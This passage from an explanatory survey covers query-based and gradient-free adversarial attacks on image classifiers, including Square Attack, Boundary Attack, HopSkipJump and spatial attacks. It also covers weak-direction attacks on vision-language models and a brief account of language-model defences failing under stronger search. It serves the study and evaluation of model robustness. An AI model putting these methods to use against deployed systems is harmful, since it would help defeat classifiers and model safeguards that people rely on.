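where h is a small step and eᵢ changes only that number. For the linear score x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ at (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), raising x₂ by 0.001 gives 0.098 and lowering it gives 0.102. The difference is −0.004, and dividing by 0.002 gives the correct slope of −2.

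Estimating each number in the gradient takes two queries, so one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144. Ten PGD steps would take 61,440. For Inception v3, which classifies 299 × 299-pixel colour images, one gradient takes 536,406 queries, or about three hours at 20 milliseconds each. Chen and colleagues therefore update a few pixel values at a time, start with a coarse version of the perturbation and concentrate on the pixels that matter most. They report success comparable to that of a leading gradient-based attack of the time.

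These attacks don't need the model's weights, but they still have the problems of relying on a gradient. If the scores are flat around an image, both queries return the same value and the estimated slope is zero. PGD follows the same gradient that these attacks estimate, so there is little reason to expect them to find different errors.

### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. Its L∞ attack tries large, simple changes to the input and keeps the ones that help the attack.

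1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour value by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. At first it covers 5% of the image, and it shrinks on a fixed schedule.
3. In each colour channel, set the perturbation throughout the square to +ε or −ε, chosen at random.
4. Query the model and compute the correct class's lead over the best wrong class.
5. Keep the change if the lead has shrunk and undo it otherwise.
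6. Repeat from step 2 until the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

The first square is 7 × 7 pixels for a CIFAR-10 image. The attack compares losses at points that are far apart, so a flat stretch or a small dip between them does not affect the comparison.

They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The table compares the attack with Bandits, which estimates the gradient from scores with fewer queries than central differences. The query counts cover only successful attacks.

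| Network | Bandits: failures | Bandits: average queries | Square Attack: failures | Square Attack: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 3.4% | 957 | 0.3% | 197 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 727 | 0.0% | 73 |
| VGG-16 | 2.0% | 394 | 0.0% | 31 |

The median for VGG-16 was a single query, so the random stripes alone were enough to cause a misclassification for at least half of the photographs. The stripes don't depend on the photograph or the network's weights, so random perturbations can sometimes cause errors. A pattern with some structure may not cancel inside a network's filters the way independent noise in each pixel mostly does.

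On ResNet-50, the search needed 73 queries when it changed squares of pixels and 401 when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs. Squares help because a convolutional network applies small filters to every patch of the image, and a square contains more whole patches than any other shape of the same area. With 3 × 3 filters, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 whole patches, while a 3 × 12 rectangle contains 10. The attack's design therefore uses knowledge of how these networks process images, even though the attack uses no gradient.

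These counts are for networks from 2014 and 2015 and are now mainly of historical interest. An attack tuned to convolutional filters may need more queries on other architectures.

Random search can also find errors that PGD misses. Under an L2 bound of 2.5, the digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L∞ attacks kept 69.2% accuracy against one run of PGD, 36.0% against 100 runs from random starting points, and 2.4% against one run of the Square Attack, which uses random search. According to Ford and colleagues, this network had learned to threshold pixel values. A threshold function is flat on either side of the threshold, which may be why gradient steps made so little progress.

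Two training methods proposed as defences, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, produced a loss with many local peaks. On digits with ε = 0.3, the network trained with clean logit pairing kept 62.4% accuracy under one run of PGD and 4.1% under 10,000 runs. The Square Attack reduced accuracy to 6.1% in one run.

### Searching with only the predicted class

Many deployed models return a label but no scores. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduces the Boundary Attack for this setting. The attack starts from a large perturbation that already changes the label, then makes it smaller.

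1. Draw random images until the model gives one of them a wrong label. For a targeted attack, start from any image that the model puts in the target class.
2. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original photograph the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. If the label is still wrong after that, continue from the new point. Otherwise go back.
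5. Adjust the step sizes and repeat from step 2 until no further progress towards the original is possible.

The adjustment relies on the boundary being nearly flat over short distances. At a flat boundary, about half of all sideways steps stay on the wrong side, so a much lower share means the steps are too long.

Brendel and colleagues divided each perturbation's squared length by the number of pixel values and took the median over all images. On CIFAR-10, the median for their attack, which uses only the network's labels, was 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ (an L2 length of about 0.13), compared with 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the two best gradient-based attacks. On digits and three ImageNet networks, its perturbations were 12% to 28% longer than those of the best gradient-based attack. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore find perturbations almost as small as those found by an attacker who knows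 every weight.

This approach takes many queries, and researchers later tried to reduce the number. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019, first finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between the original and a misclassified image. It then adds many small random vectors to this point, one at a time, and gets the model's label for each result. To estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, it adds up the vectors that produce a wrong label and subtracts the others. It then takes a step in that direction and returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original.

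HopSkipJump does not use the model's gradient, but it follows an estimate of a gradient built from the labels the model gives to randomly perturbed inputs. Each label carries little information, but the estimate improves with more of them. If the boundary is flat and the input has 3,072 dimensions, 100 random perturbations give a direction whose cosine with the true one is about 0.14, and 1,000 raise it to about 0.41. A single random direction typically has a cosine of 0.018.

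Other attacks avoid estimating the gradient. According to *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023), RayS turns the search for the nearest boundary into a choice among discrete directions. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions at the same distance. If the label changes along only one, that direction is better, and the attacker does not need to find exactly where either meets the boundary. In tests on six image classifiers, this raised the success rate when queries were limited.

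*A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) also counts transfer attacks as decision-based. These attacks usually compute perturbations from the gradient of a substitute model, so "decision-based" describes what the attacker can observe of the target model, and a decision-based attack may still use a gradient.

A language model's input consists of discrete pieces of text, so a gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of replacing one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences for language models with several kinds of search, some of which use no gradient. Most of the defences failed in the large majority of cases, although their developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The developers had tested with weak searches, which made the models look robust, as had happened with the image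 defences of 2018.

### Errors that the standard search does not look for

PGD looks for a small change in pixel values that raises the loss for the correct class. Some errors lie outside that description.

Shifting a picture by one pixel preserves its class but can change pixel values greatly. If a vertical edge between black and white crosses a CIFAR-10 image, the shift changes 96 numbers by 1 each on a scale of 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 9.8. The largest L2 distance possible within the usual L∞ bound is 1.74. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, therefore limited the angle of rotation and the size of the shift instead of the change in pixel values. These transformations have only three parameters, one angle and two shifts, so they could try 775 combinations for each image. This grid search found many more errors than gradient steps on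 the same parameters, because the loss had many local peaks. Training against L∞ perturbations gave little protection.

Grid search works here because the space is small. A grid over pixel changes, with only two options for each of the 3,072 pixel values, would have 2³⁰⁷² combinations. Gradient steps fail on rotations, but PGD, which also uses them, usually succeeds in the much larger space of pixel changes.

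In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) looked for images that people cannot recognise but a network classifies with high confidence. They mainly used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a collection of images and keeps the images that score higher for some class. The search produced abstract patterns and static that networks assigned to familiar classes with more than 99% confidence. These images are not adversarial examples because they have no true class.

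A weighted sum can produce the same effect. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 weights of size 0.02, an image scores 15.4 if each of its values differs from the average by 0.25 in the direction of its weight. A two-class model turns that score into a confidence above 99.9999%, even if the image looks like static. The softmax makes this worse because it divides all the probability among the known classes, with no option for "none of these".

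The opposite error occurs when a perturbation changes the true class but not the network's prediction. Suppose the true class depends on the sign of x₁ + x₂, but the classifier uses only x₁. Moving from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.5, −0.8) changes the true class, while the classifier's score remains 0.5. This is the reverse of the consistent attacks of Vilucchio and colleagues, which change the classifier's score but not the true score. PGD cannot reveal such an error because it searches for perturbations that change the output.

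In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) used networks whose complete output determines the input exactly, so they could run the networks backwards. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining outputs of another and computed the corresponding input. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it the class scores of the first. They traced the problem to the cross-entropy loss, because training with it encourages a network to use enough information to predict the label but not to use the rest.

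Adversarial training can even encourage this error if ε is too large. Some perturbations within the bound then change the true class, and training penalises the network for changing its prediction to match.

### Weak directions inside vision-language models

A layer can also barely respond to some changes in its own input. A weight matrix stretches inputs by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. A direction with a singular value of 0.001 is weak, because a change of 1 along it changes the output by only 0.001.

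Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, examined such directions in three models that describe images in words. Their attack moves the internal representation of an image towards the weakest directions of selected layers. According to the paper, those layers then pass on less of the information needed for a correct description. The attack still uses gradients, following them for 1,000 steps with full access to the model. It targets the model's internal representations, whereas PGD increases the loss on the output.

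A new attack was compared with existing ones by measuring, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much wording a model's description of the perturbed image shared with its description of the original. With an L∞ bound of 0.005, the strongest existing attack reduced this overlap to 0.199 on Qwen2.5-VL, and the new attack reduced it to 0.010. The corresponding figures were 0.291 and 0.236 on LLaVA-1.5, and 0.228 and 0.221 on Gemma 3. In a few other settings, an existing attack was slightly stronger. Low overlap does not always mean the description became wrong, because a correct description can be worded differently.

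Two further tests support the role of weak directions. Moving the representations towards the strongest directions of the same layers did little damage to Qwen2.5-VL. An existing attack that does not use singular values still moved the representations towards weak directions in some feed-forward layers, though not in attention layers.

The comparison between models is less convincing. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute the large effect on Qwen2.5-VL to its having the highest share of layers with very weak directions. But by their own counts, the smallest singular value is below 0.001 in 27.7% of LLaVA-1.5's layers and 24.9% of Qwen2.5-VL's, and the new attack gained much less on LLaVA-1.5. Weak directions also cannot explain the whole effect. A change of at most 0.005 per pixel value has to grow in earlier layers before it can redirect a representation, and it can grow only along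 directions in which the network is sensitive. The researchers did not test attacks without gradients, so it is unknown whether one would find these perturbations.

### Different errors, or another route to the same ones

Attacks that use no gradient can give results close to those of gradient-based attacks. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack and the best gradient-based attacks found errors at nearly the same distance. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit network to resist perturbations within an L∞ bound of 0.3. Within that bound, its accuracy was 88.25% under the Square Attack and 88.13% under the best gradient-based attack. The attacks may still have found different perturbations, because Paiton and colleagues found errors at similar distances in many perpendicular directions.

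Stevinson and colleagues found that, in their classifier with 90 classes, the Square Attack's perturbations followed the predicted best direction much less closely than PGD's did. That classifier is linear until it chooses the largest score, so only the part of a perturbation along the predicted direction helps an attack on a given pair of classes. The rest of the Square Attack's perturbation is probably left over from its random search. In this case the two attacks seem to have exploited the same weakness, though the Square Attack did so less efficiently.

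No one appears to have directly measured how often gradient-free attacks on ordinary image classifiers find adversarial bugs. Crawford and colleagues scored only PGD perturbations. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared success rates and query counts, and Brendel and colleagues compared perturbation lengths. Menn and colleagues saw outlines in averaged Square perturbations, which shows that random search can find data patterns, but not how often it does.

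The mixture could differ for reasons unrelated to the gradient. The Boundary Attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, and PGD produced the highest share of apparent bugs at small ε, so the Boundary Attack may return many bugs because its perturbations are small. Random search should land in broad error regions more often than in narrow dips. The Square Attack changes whole blocks of pixels, which may suit some data patterns better than others.

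A fair test would run PGD and a gradient-free attack on the same network and images with the same ε. Researchers could then apply Crawford and colleagues' score to both sets of successful perturbations, and train new networks on each set with shifted labels. If the scores and the new networks' accuracy on clean images were similar for both sets, the two attacks would be finding much the same kinds of error.
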